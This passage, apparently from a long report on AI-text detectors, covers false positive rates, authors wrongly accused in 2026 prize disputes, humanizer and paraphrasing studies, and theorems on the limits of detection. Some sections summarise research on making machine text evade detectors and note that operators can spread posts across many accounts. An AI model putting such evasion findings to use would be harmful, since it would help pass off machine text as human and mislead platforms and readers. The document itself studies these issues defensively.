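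A detector should take context into account, because a passage surrounded by thousands of clearly human words is more likely to be human than the same passage alone. It's harder to defend high confidence in opposite verdicts on the same passage. The effect of context is also a weakness in the test on scanned books, where veryfineprint submitted each book whole. The human prose around each segment may have kept it from being flagged, and isolated excerpts might have produced more false positives.

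In *Holoalphabetic Sentences*, scalingdataops quotes Pangram Labs' general answer to criticism from individual cases, which is that Pangram is a statistical model that works from text alone, so people should test its accuracy statistically. The company publishes benchmarks for every version and points to outside tests by teams at the universities of Chicago and Maryland. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one bad result discredits the tool. deBoer went looking for failures, so his examples can't show how often an ordinary user would meet one. But a defence based on averages also implies that some verdicts will be wrong, and the person accused can't show from the score that theirs is one of them.

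Accusers can also choose which passages to test. veryfineprint estimates that Stephen King has published about 11.4 million words, enough for about 32,000 segments. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about three of them as AI. Someone determined to find a suspicious passage by a prolific author could therefore expect to find one, even with an excellent detector, and readers who saw only that passage wouldn't know about the thousands that passed.

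### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

Detector scores became public accusations in two disputes over short story prizes in 2026. In May, the Commonwealth Foundation named Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad and Tobago, as a regional winner of its Short Story Prize for "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers soon alleged that AI had written some or all of it. Some posted detector results, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said Pangram flagged it at 100%, according to Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*, which collects press reports on the case.

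The story had appeared on the website of the literary magazine Granta, whose publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked the chatbot Claude whether it was AI-generated. Rausing (2026) reported that Claude concluded the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but had doubts about a few passages that didn't fit the pattern. She added that the criticism might reflect AI bias and that perhaps nobody would ever know the truth. Gibbs and Coto (2026) report in *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize* that the case went viral after her statement.

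Nazir says the story is his own. In interviews that Slashdot quotes, he says he wrote six or seven drafts. Diabetes has damaged the nerves in his fingers, so he dictates to his phone. He can see only three or four lines at a time and perfects each one before moving on, which he says is why the prose is so polished. He says the image of light on a sink, which critics had singled out, comes from the east-facing kitchen of his childhood.

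The Foundation had refused to run unpublished stories through AI checkers, citing consent and ownership, and said it had to rely on trust until a dependable tool existed (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). It then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. The Foundation announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*).

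The accusation still had consequences. Granta ended its partnership of more than a decade with the prize. The Foundation postponed the opening of its next competition to January 2027 while it reviewed its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026). Nazir, who was undergoing chemotherapy, said he was afraid to publish anything new because the attacks hadn't stopped.

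The second dispute began in October, days after the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". In The Atlantic, the journalist Vauhini Vara suggested that the story seemed to be AI-written and reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza denied using AI. In *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, Mutsaka (2026) reports that Kundizeza said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. He also said the change from his earlier style was not suspicious, because writers try new genres and improve over the years.

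In a month-long review, the prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator also analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page reports that the story developed across four Word documents from April to June 2025, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stands.

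The Atlantic defended its article when NPR asked for comment, saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human, so it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the tool was right about this one. That result is evidence against the explanation that Pangram simply mistakes African literary English for AI text, but the sample is small. By the rule of three, no flags among 25 stories is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 12% on such writing. Many of the 25 also predate chatbots, so they can't show how Pangram handles the work of people writing now.

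Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern of accusations racism. NPR reports that all the authors accused in the year's award scandals were nonwhite, and asks who decides which texts to check. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, denied using AI, but the organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped his book from their longlist after an investigation. The OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026) reports that the debut novelist Jerry Falade lost a $2 million publishing deal despite his denial. His agent and publishers said they couldn't verify the manuscript's origins, and that doubt was enough to end the deal without proof that he had used AI.

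In *Stylometric Summer?*, anotherpanacea argues that Pangram can't give the real reason for a flag, because its network learned features that people have no names for, and a separate model adds the explanatory notes afterwards. An accused writer therefore has no stated reason to contest and must turn to evidence from outside the text. Drafts and timestamps can show that a story developed over weeks, and both prizes found them persuasive. But they can't prove that no sentence came from a chatbot, and some writers don't keep drafts. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still rely on the Pangram score, and that anyone who argues against it looks "anti-tech".

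Writers who have never faced a public scandal are changing their prose as well. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. She didn't get the job. The client cited experience and fit, but McGraw believes the flags were the reason. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026), checks his work in Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to avoid being flagged. False positive rates don't include these changes, because the detector never flags the final text.

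### How low should the rate be?

The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers* reports the error rates claimed by Turnitin, a company whose software checks student essays. Turnitin said its detector wrongly flagged 4% of human-written sentences and less than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if the detector rated it more than 20% AI-written. At 4%, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two wrongly flagged sentences on average. At 1%, a million honest essays would lead to 10,000 false accusations. In 2023 Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that nobody would accept a self-driving car that crashed 4% or even 1% of the time. He proposed a limit of 0.01% for detectors used on students, which would allow 100 false accusations per million honest essays.

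Feizi thought at the time that no detector could meet his standard. Pangram's advertised rate is less than half his limit, and its result on the 25,996 student essays falls just short of confirming that Pangram meets that limit. Besides a low average error rate, Feizi wanted Turnitin to let independent researchers test its software on real student essays and to address failures in each subgroup, which is the right demand if errors cluster.

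A fixed limit such as 0.01% ignores the base rate. A platform can instead choose the precision it wants, P, and work backwards:

highest acceptable false positive rate = b × true positive rate × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − b))

Suppose a platform wants 99% of its flags to be correct while catching 95% of AI text. If 5% of its posts are AI-written, it needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%. If only 0.5% are AI-written, it needs a rate of about 0.005%. Feizi's limit would be stricter than necessary in the first case and too loose in the second.

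Literary organisations have mostly avoided saying what error rate they would accept. The Caine Prize says that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for deciding authorship, and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing anyone on a detector's result alone. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, thinks what happens after a flag matters as much as the error rate. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he told NPR that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. A writer can send a wrongly rejected story to another magazine, but a public accusation would still damage the writer's reputation there.

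## How much does rewriting weaken detection?

Most of the error rates cited so far are for text that nobody tried to disguise. Someone who wants AI text to pass as human can reword it by hand or run it through a humanizer, which raises the detector's false negative rate. The effect ranges from almost none to near-total evasion, depending on the tool, the detector and the kind of text.

### Why rewording works

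*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text's content, the information it conveys, from its expression, the way it conveys that information. "The restaurant was busy, but the service remained excellent" and "They were packed and still looked after us" have roughly the same content but share no words. Detectors respond mainly to expression, such as how predictable each word is or which phrasings recur, so a rewrite can remove most of their evidence without changing the meaning.

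Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that GPTZero and Pangram classify text from base models as mostly human. The detectors therefore respond to traces of assistant training rather than to machine origin, so text that loses those traces can pass even if a machine wrote every word.

Content also holds some evidence of AI writing, and it is apparently harder to disguise than style. Bao and colleagues had an LLM make two altered copies of each text, one that kept the ideas in plainer wording and one that kept the style but blurred the ideas. They scored the original and both copies with an existing statistical detector. On AI texts that people, commercial tools or other LLMs had humanized, combining the three scores improved the AUROC by 22.3% over a strong baseline detector.

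### The experiments of 2023

The idea that paraphrasing defeats detectors owes much to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which also contains the theorem about the best possible detector. The researchers had GPT-2 Medium, a small and already old model, write 1,000 news passages of about 300 tokens each, and had a second model paraphrase them.

In this experiment, paraphrasing cut the AUROC of DetectGPT, a statistical test, from 0.965 to 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It weakened OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, which was trained to detect GPT-2 text, much less. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught all of the original passages and about 92% of the paraphrased ones. The detection rate dropped to 80% when the attacker could check several versions of each passage against the classifier and keep the one it rated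 least likely to be AI-written.

Sadasivan and colleagues also paid people to rate paraphrases out of five. For one paraphrasing model, 70% of the rewrites scored at least four for preserving the content, and 89% scored at least four for grammar and quality. But this model was larger than the one used to evade DetectGPT, and it rewrote different texts, so the ratings don't show how well the passages that evaded DetectGPT read.

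### What later benchmarks found

Later tests separated kinds of rewriting that the early work had treated alike. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used four small open-weight models to produce matched versions of each of 1,800 human texts. The table shows how much two statistical detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT is a faster successor to DetectGPT.

| Kind of text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
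|---|---|---|
| Written by an LLM | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Written by an LLM, then rewritten by the same LLM | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by an LLM | 30.8% | 15.1% |

The detectors lost only 10 to 13 percentage points when a model reworded its own text, presumably because both versions came from the same model. They lost far more on human writing that an LLM had reworded. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors and found the same pattern. Whether a detector should flag a person's reworded draft is a separate question, so the bottom row isn't simply a measure of failure.

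Some attempts to make text sound human don't work. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had a small model humanize machine-written text three times, and a trained classifier still caught 95% of it. The machine text already used a wider range of verbs than human writing, and the rewrites widened the gap. But the same classifier also flagged 76% of human-written scientific abstracts, so the 95% is weaker evidence for detectors than it looks. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold enough to stop these false positives, the classifier caught only 1.2% of machine text.

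In one test on newer models, two detectors did worse than guessing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from 2026 US government news releases and speeches in stereotypical chatbot prose. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39 in telling the rewrites from the originals. Both usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the AI version. Wang and colleagues don't know why. They ruled out line breaks as the cause, but not differences in length.

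Given this result, a platform can't assume that a detector that worked on 2023 models still ranks texts in the right order. The test covered only AI rewrites of human text in a single genre, however, so the two detectors may still work on other text from 2026 models. On a larger set of 92 government passages, which included older ones, both detectors were only slightly better than guessing on the AI versions, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Running those versions through an open-source humanizer made them easier for both detectors to catch, raising the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.69.

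Jev, a newer kind of general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, did better on the same 92 passages. Asked only who had produced each text, it had an AUROC of 0.94 on the AI versions and 0.86 after humanizing. However, at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written, which would make it unusable for accusing anyone.

### Commercial humanizers

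Wang and colleagues also examined commercial humanizers. A public leaderboard tests 11 of them on 33 AI-written texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles. It publishes seven commercial detectors' estimates of the probability that a person wrote each rewritten text. In October 2026, the tools' average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. Two tools scored below 0.2, so they barely fooled the detectors, and the other nine scored 0.60 or more.

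Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check whether the rewriting tools kept every number, name and quotation from the original texts. Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such detail. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of those 20 texts had a detail changed or missing after rewriting.

Quotations account for much of this, but many were sample phrases or rhetorical questions rather than anybody's actual words, so rewording them did little harm. The tools damaged numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the texts. These figures are rough because each tool was tested on so few texts, and because the checking program sometimes misses damage and sometimes flags harmless changes. For example, it missed a rewrite that changed advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, because the number two also appeared elsewhere in the rewrite.

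The study found no reliable link between how well a tool evades detection and how much it damages the text. The tool with the lowest human-likeness score altered details in 55% of the texts, while another that scored 0.87 altered details in 35%.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) reviewed 19 humanizers and paraphrasers for Pangram Labs in *DAMAGE* and found that all of them also tended to make the writing worse. Some inserted invented citations or strings of question marks. GPT-4o preferred the humanized version of a passage to the original 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% of the time for the worst.

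Platforms therefore can't assume a single detection rate for "humanized text." Rewriting text to evade detection often makes it less accurate or less well written, but how much this matters depends on what the text is for. A wrong figure can ruin a news article or a product comparison. A vague five-star review may contain no checkable facts, as with 13 of the 33 texts on the leaderboard, and its author may not care how well it reads.

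### Training detectors on humanized text

Detector companies can respond by adding humanized text to their training data. Masrour and colleagues first tested GPTZero and Binoculars on academic essays, at a false positive rate of 5%. Humanizing the AI essays cut GPTZero's detection rate from 99.7% to 60% and Binoculars' from 94% to 28%. They then trained their own classifier with and without humanized examples. At the default threshold, the version trained with them caught 97% of humanized AI essays, compared with 73% for the version trained without them.

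The false positive rate also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%. On the platform from the previous section, with 95,000 human and 5,000 AI posts a day, wrong flags would rise from about 260 a day to about 3,230. Even if somebody had humanized all 5,000 AI posts, the retrained classifier would catch only about 1,220 more of them, and it would wrongly flag almost 3,000 more human posts.

Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the retrained classifier flagging text more readily in general. With both versions set to a false positive rate of 5%, the one trained without humanized text caught 95.7% of the humanized essays and the retrained one caught 98.3%, a much smaller gap. However, the retrained classifier also caught 93% of the output from a humanizer that the researchers had built specifically to beat it.

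Pangram (2025) reported that its detector caught at least 90% of the output of each of 20 humanizers, and all of it for ten of them. The company said it had internal models that caught nearly everything, but it would not release them because they also flagged more human writing. It also said that most of the text its detector misses is so garbled that a reader would notice.

These are a vendor's own figures, although the BFI test of one humanizer also found that Pangram remained accurate where GPTZero did not. They also go out of date quickly. Pangram reported catching 90% of one brand's output in August 2025. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 96% or more of the AI-written or AI-edited abstracts that had been put through a newer version of the same brand. Yet the same brand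 scored only 0.13 on the October 2026 leaderboard. The texts, the humanizer's settings and the detectors all differed between the tests, and any of these could explain the gap.

### Is it worth catching only careless users?

Defenders of detectors argue that most people who post AI text never try to hide it. Undisguised AI text seems to be common, even among professionals. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written through GPTZero, which flagged 392 as at least partly AI-written. If the writers of those 392 articles used AI and tried to disguise it, both detectors still flagged their articles.

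But detectors miss people who successfully evade them, so this kind of evidence will always make evasion look rarer than it is. There is also clear demand for humanizers. When Masrour and colleagues looked at OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, two of the four most popular writing tools were humanizers.

When more AI users disguise their text, a larger share of the people flagged are innocent. Suppose that the detector on the platform above catches 95% of plain AI text and 30% of humanized text, and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. If one in ten AI posts is humanized, the detector catches 4,425 of the 5,000 AI posts, and 82% of its flags are correct. If nine in ten are humanized, it catches 1,825 but still wrongly flags the same 950 human posts, so only 66% of its flags are correct.

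Catching careless users is most useful where people have little reason to disguise AI-written text. On a hobby forum or a question-and-answer site, someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer usually wants to save time, and few would pay for a humanizer to disguise such a quick post. A detector could filter out much of this material. It could do the same for a magazine that receives many unedited chatbot stories from people hoping for a quick fee.

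Detection is harder in schools because a student facing a failing grade has a strong reason to learn how to avoid it, and classmates can share what works. Over time, the students who are flagged will increasingly be those who don't know about humanizers, along with any flagged by mistake. A detector may still deter some students, but its catch rate on unedited chatbot essays would be a poor guide to how much cheating it finds.

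Detectors are least useful against organised operators, such as sellers of fake reviews or people running propaganda accounts. An operator can set up a rewriting step once and apply it to thousands of posts, so a detector that caught nearly all of an operation's posts one week might miss most of them the next. The factual errors and clumsy prose that rewriting can introduce are unlikely to deter such an operator. Moderators would make matters worse by clearing posts with low detector scores, because this would most benefit the operators who tried hardest to hide.

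## Does mathematics rule out reliable detection?

If rewriting can make AI text more like human writing, a better rewriter or a better model might one day make the two indistinguishable, and then no detector could work. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this concern, and it has become the main mathematical argument that reliable detection is impossible. The theorem is correct, but it seriously limits detection only when AI text and human text are close in a precise sense, and nobody has shown that they are.

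### Measuring the gap between two writers

Suppose that a person and an LLM each end every email with one of three phrases, with these invented probabilities:

| Phrase | Person | LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best wishes" | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| "Cheers" | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| "I hope this helps" | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The total variation distance (TV) between the two writers is half the sum of the differences, which here is 0.5. For real writing, the sum runs over every possible text x:

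TV = ½ × sum of |P(x from the AI) − P(x from a person)|

TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they have no text in common. It also equals the largest difference, for any set of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in that set. In the example, that set contains only "I hope this helps", which the LLM uses 50 percentage points more often.

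### A ceiling for every detector

Once its user has set a threshold, a detector flags some set of texts and passes the rest. Its true and false positive rates are the probabilities that the AI and the person give to that set, so they can't differ by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The inequality keeps that curve below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises until it reaches 1. The area lost above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

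AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

The last column below uses a related formula from *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026). If half the texts are AI-written, the lowest average error any detector can achieve is ½ × (1 − TV).

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at 1% false positives | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
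| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |

These limits apply to every detector that sees only the text, however much training data or computing power it has. Catching 90% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, out of a maximum of 1.

Most detectors can't reach the AUROC ceiling. In the email example, the ceiling is 0.875, but the best possible detector, which ranks phrases by how much more often the LLM uses them than people do, has an AUROC of 0.785.

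### Perfect and useful detectors

A detector that never makes a mistake requires a total variation distance (TV) of exactly 1 between human and AI text. As Schnell explains, this means that no text could come from both sources. But a person and an LLM could both write "Thanks, that fixed it", and probably any ordinary essay too. Perfect detection is therefore impossible, and the proof doesn't depend on how good LLMs become.

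This claim is much weaker than it sounds. With a total variation distance of 0.97, the best detector would misclassify about 1.5% of an even mix of human and AI texts, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

A TV below 1 doesn't mean a detector must flag human writing. Suppose an LLM puts a phrase no human would ever write into half of its texts, and otherwise writes exactly like a person. TV is then 0.5, and a detector that looks for the phrase catches half of the AI text with no false positives. That might be enough for a forum trying to reduce spam, but a school would still miss half of its AI-written essays.

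### Several texts from one source

Within months, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues published the best-known reply to the theorem, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They pointed out that the theorem's limit for a single text may not matter if the detector can see many texts from the same source. In their example, a detector considers all the posts from a Twitter account that might be a bot. The TV between two collections of posts is usually much larger than between two single posts.

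A detector that flags every email ending in "I hope this helps" catches 60% of the LLM's emails and wrongly flags 10% of the person's. If it had ten emails from each account and instead flagged accounts that ended at least four of them with the phrase, it would catch 94.5% of LLM accounts and wrongly flag 1.3% of human ones.

The general proof works in the same way. If the TV between single texts is δ, there is some set of texts that the AI produces with a probability δ higher than a person does. The detector counts how many of n independent texts fall in that set and puts its threshold halfway between the two expected counts. A standard result on random fluctuations then gives:

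each error rate ≤ e^(−nδ²/2)

The errors shrink exponentially with the number of texts, so detection is possible in principle whenever the two distributions differ at all. The number of texts needed grows with 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it. (Ghosal and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but the formula they quote has the same 1/δ².) To guarantee that both error rates are below 1%, a detector needs 37 texts if δ is 0.5, about 920 if it is 0.1, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01. Easier cases need fewer texts, such as the email example, where δ is 0.5 and 18 emails are enough.

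This is a strong argument for judging accounts instead of single posts. If δ is 0.1 for a single post, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of AI posts, but it could classify accounts with 920 independent posts almost perfectly. New accounts are still hard to classify because they have few posts. The TV over n independent posts is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is 0.41 for five posts, so a detector with the same false positive rate could catch at most 42% of AI accounts. An operator can keep accounts this hard to detect by posting only a few times from each of many accounts.

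Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared had an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors on GPT-3.5 text rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. These detectors were weak to begin with, so the experiments are better evidence that more text helps than of how much it would help a detector that is already good.

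### When more posts make the error worse

The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but an account's posts usually aren't. An account that posts the same message 900 times gives the detector only one distinct sample. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent texts by grouping them, for example by topic. The number of texts needed rises with the size of the groups and with how strongly the texts in each group resemble one another. Detection remains possible under their assumptions, but a platform can't tell whether it has enough texts from the number of posts alone.

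A more serious problem is that every post on a human account comes from the same person. The proof compares the LLM with a single, known distribution of human writing, but individuals differ consistently from the average. Suppose that a helpdesk worker ends half of their emails with "I hope this helps". A detector that flags any email with this phrase wrongly flags half of the worker's emails. A detector that looks at 18 emails, and flags accounts that use the phrase in at least six, wrongly flags the worker 95% of the time. Looking at more emails makes the error more likely because the detector compares the LLM with average human writing rather than with this worker's.

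Accounts that mix AI text with human text are also harder to detect. The proof in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) covers machine text in which a share α is human-like, which shrinks the gap the detector can use from δ to (1 − α)δ. The detector needs four times as many texts for the same guarantee if half of the text is human-like, and 100 times as many if 90% is.

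### There is no single distribution of human writing

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, built a theory around people like the helpdesk worker. A university usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so a detector has to work for a whole range of writers, some of them much closer to AI text than others. If one student's writing is within a TV of δ of the AI's, the inequality above applies to that student, whose false positive rate must be at least the detector's true positive rate minus δ. Averaging over all students gives:

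average false positive rate ≥ share of such students × (true positive rate − δ)

In Garland's illustration, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays. A better detector can't lower this minimum, because it comes from how similar those students' writing is to AI text.

But Garland chose these numbers to match the high false positive rates in earlier studies, and acknowledges that nobody has measured the real ones. The inequality can also be used in reverse, to limit the possible overlap given a measured false positive rate. Pangram flagged none of 25,996 student essays, which puts its average false positive rate below about 0.012%. If it catches 80% of AI essays at the same setting, no more than about one in 6,500 of those student writers can be within 0.05 of AI text. Either the overlap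 in that population is tiny, or the detector misses much more AI writing by students than its other results suggest.

The theory is more worrying for a university that wants to protect every student. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and even one student writes within 0.05 of AI text, the detector can catch at most 6% of all AI essays. A test that pools thousands of writers can't show that a detector meets this standard, because the average error rate can be low even when the rate for some students is high.

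Garland expects tightly constrained assignments, such as a 500-word summary of an article, to increase the overlap because they leave both students and LLMs less room to vary. Schnell, however, describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test for graduate school applicants. Jiang and colleagues reported that the detectors separated these essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Specialising in one narrow task may improve a detector's accuracy more than the similarity of the essays reduces it.

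### Do models converge on human writing?

The theorem predicts that detection will get harder only if TV falls as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues state that they are assuming this fall, and they acknowledge that estimating the true TV from samples is extremely difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 300-token passages has more than 1,400 digits. No collection of text is large enough to measure how often people write each one.

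They offered two pieces of evidence for the assumption. They first trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, where they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. They then compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on. To make the calculation manageable, they replaced each token with one of five group labels. The estimated TV was again lower for larger models. But grouping tokens can hide differences and can't create them, so the estimates are only lower limits, and they could fall while the true TV stayed close to 1.

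Ganie (2025) argues in *Uncertainty in Authorship* that the way developers train LLMs makes AI text converge with human text. Training adjusts a model to make human text as probable as possible, which reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human and AI text. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance (TV) between them is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if the divergence goes to zero, TV does too.

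The inequality is sound, but it gives a useful bound only if the model is almost perfect. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, so guaranteeing a TV of 0.1 or less on a 500-token passage would require an average divergence of no more than 0.00004 per token (in natural-log units). Even if training reduces the divergence, that does not show it will fall this low.

The argument also covers only base models. Instruction tuning seems to widen the gap between human and AI text, since the detector in *SPADE* had a much higher AUROC on instruction-tuned models than on base ones. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a good writing assistant doesn't need to match the human distribution. Someone with moderate English who asks an LLM to improve a letter wants the result to differ from what they would have written. The distributions could converge, but developers would have to aim for that,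 and most of their customers aren't asking for it.

Ganie's title calls perfect detection "mathematically impossible", which is true, though for the simpler reason that human and AI writing overlap. Ganie also proposes an uncertainty principle, modelled on Heisenberg's in physics, under which the more certain a text's authorship is, the less natural the writing must be. Ganie introduces this principle by analogy rather than deriving it, so it doesn't strengthen the case against detectors.

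### What current accuracy shows about the gap

Nobody can measure TV directly, but it must be at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the trusted human ones, so the TV between the two collections is probably at least about 0.97. Even for Epoch AI's imitations of particular authors, Pangram's results imply a TV of roughly 0.9.

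These figures rule out the claim that current AI text is already almost indistinguishable from human text, at least for unedited English prose of several hundred words. Part of the gap may come from accidental differences in topic or format between the two collections. The figures don't apply to short posts. Schnell notes that the best detector can't find a text harder to classify than a shorter passage contained in it, but a ten-word reply may contain almost none of the evidence.

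Poor accuracy, on the other hand, doesn't show that TV is small, because a detector may overlook differences that exist. Garland makes this point about classifiers in general. GPTZero and Pangram, for example, classify most text from base models as human. But *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) reports that Binoculars caught 92% of the base-model text in its tests, with a target false positive rate of 5%. Three base models wrote that text by continuing short openings from encyclopedia passages, news articles and stories. The results imply an average TV of at least about 0.87. The studies used different models and texts, but the failure of the two commercial detectors is not evidence that base models write just like people.

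A detector that is accurate now may not stay accurate. A developer could train a model to imitate human writing, and a user could rewrite a model's output until it reads more like a person's.

### Theorems about altered text

Two papers from 2026 examine deliberate changes to AI text. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that, under strong assumptions, rewriting guided by samples of human writing can bring AI text close to a human target distribution. This supports the convergence premise better than the general progress of LLMs does, because the rewriting deliberately aims for convergence. But the paper doesn't show that any existing humanizer achieves this, since it contains no experiments and its guarantees depend on quantities that can get worse for longer texts.

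Li and colleagues studied AI text in which a share of the tokens have been replaced. Their theorem, which allows for many kinds of human writer and for words that depend on the words before them, gives an exact threshold for detection. If the replaced share is large enough for the altered text to match at least one possible human writer exactly, no detector can reliably tell the two apart. Below that share, the best detector's worst-case errors shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

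In the email example, the amount of editing needed to pass as human depends on which humans the detector has to allow for. The LLM uses "I hope this helps" six times as often as the original person, so somebody replacing its sign-offs at random would have to replace five in six to match that person's habits. If the possible writers include the helpdesk worker, replacing one in six is enough.

A platform can't use the boundary directly, because it would need to know the full range of human writers and the share of text that had changed. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't give a minimum text length.

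Their experiments show that some of the loss in detection caused by editing is avoidable. When they replaced about 20% of each AI passage with human text in random places, the share that Binoculars caught fell from 92% to 59%, because a few surprising human words outweighed the evidence from the rest of the passage. Limiting how much any single token could count towards classifying a passage as human raised the share to 86%, with the false positive rate still below 5%. But on RAID, a public benchmark with 11 kinds of alteration, the same change improved Binoculars by less than one percentage point at each level of editing the researchers examined, and it made no difference on paraphrased text.

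## What counts as AI-written when a person and a model share the work?

Many people start with their own words and ask a model to change them. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the chatbot to work on the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it, rather than write something new. A detector may correctly find traces of a model in such a text, but the platform still has to decide whether to count it as AI-written.

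In August 2026, Pangram rated a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, answered that what matters is whether an op-ed makes its author's own argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute to show that where a text's words come from and where its ideas come from are separate questions.

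The table applies three possible rules to six common ways of sharing the work.

| Division of work | "No AI in the text" | "A person must choose most of the words" | "The ideas must be the writer's own" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model corrects a person's grammar | Breaks the rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model translates a person's text | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Allowed |
| A model polishes a person's draft | Breaks the rule | Depends on how much it changes | Allowed |
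| A model expands a person's notes | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Depends on how full the notes are |
| A person writes up a model's ideas | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks the rule |
| A model writes from a one-line prompt | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

The three rules agree only on the last row. A platform that bans "AI-generated content" without defining the term leaves the other five cases undecided, and its moderators will probably use whatever definition the detector's developers chose.

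In 2024, Meta labelled a real photograph of Mount Fuji "Made with AI", as Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* recounts. The photographer, Peter Yan, had used Photoshop's generative tool to remove a rubbish bin from the picture, and Meta applied the label because the edit left AI metadata in the file. Entirely generated images received the same label.

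### No agreed definition

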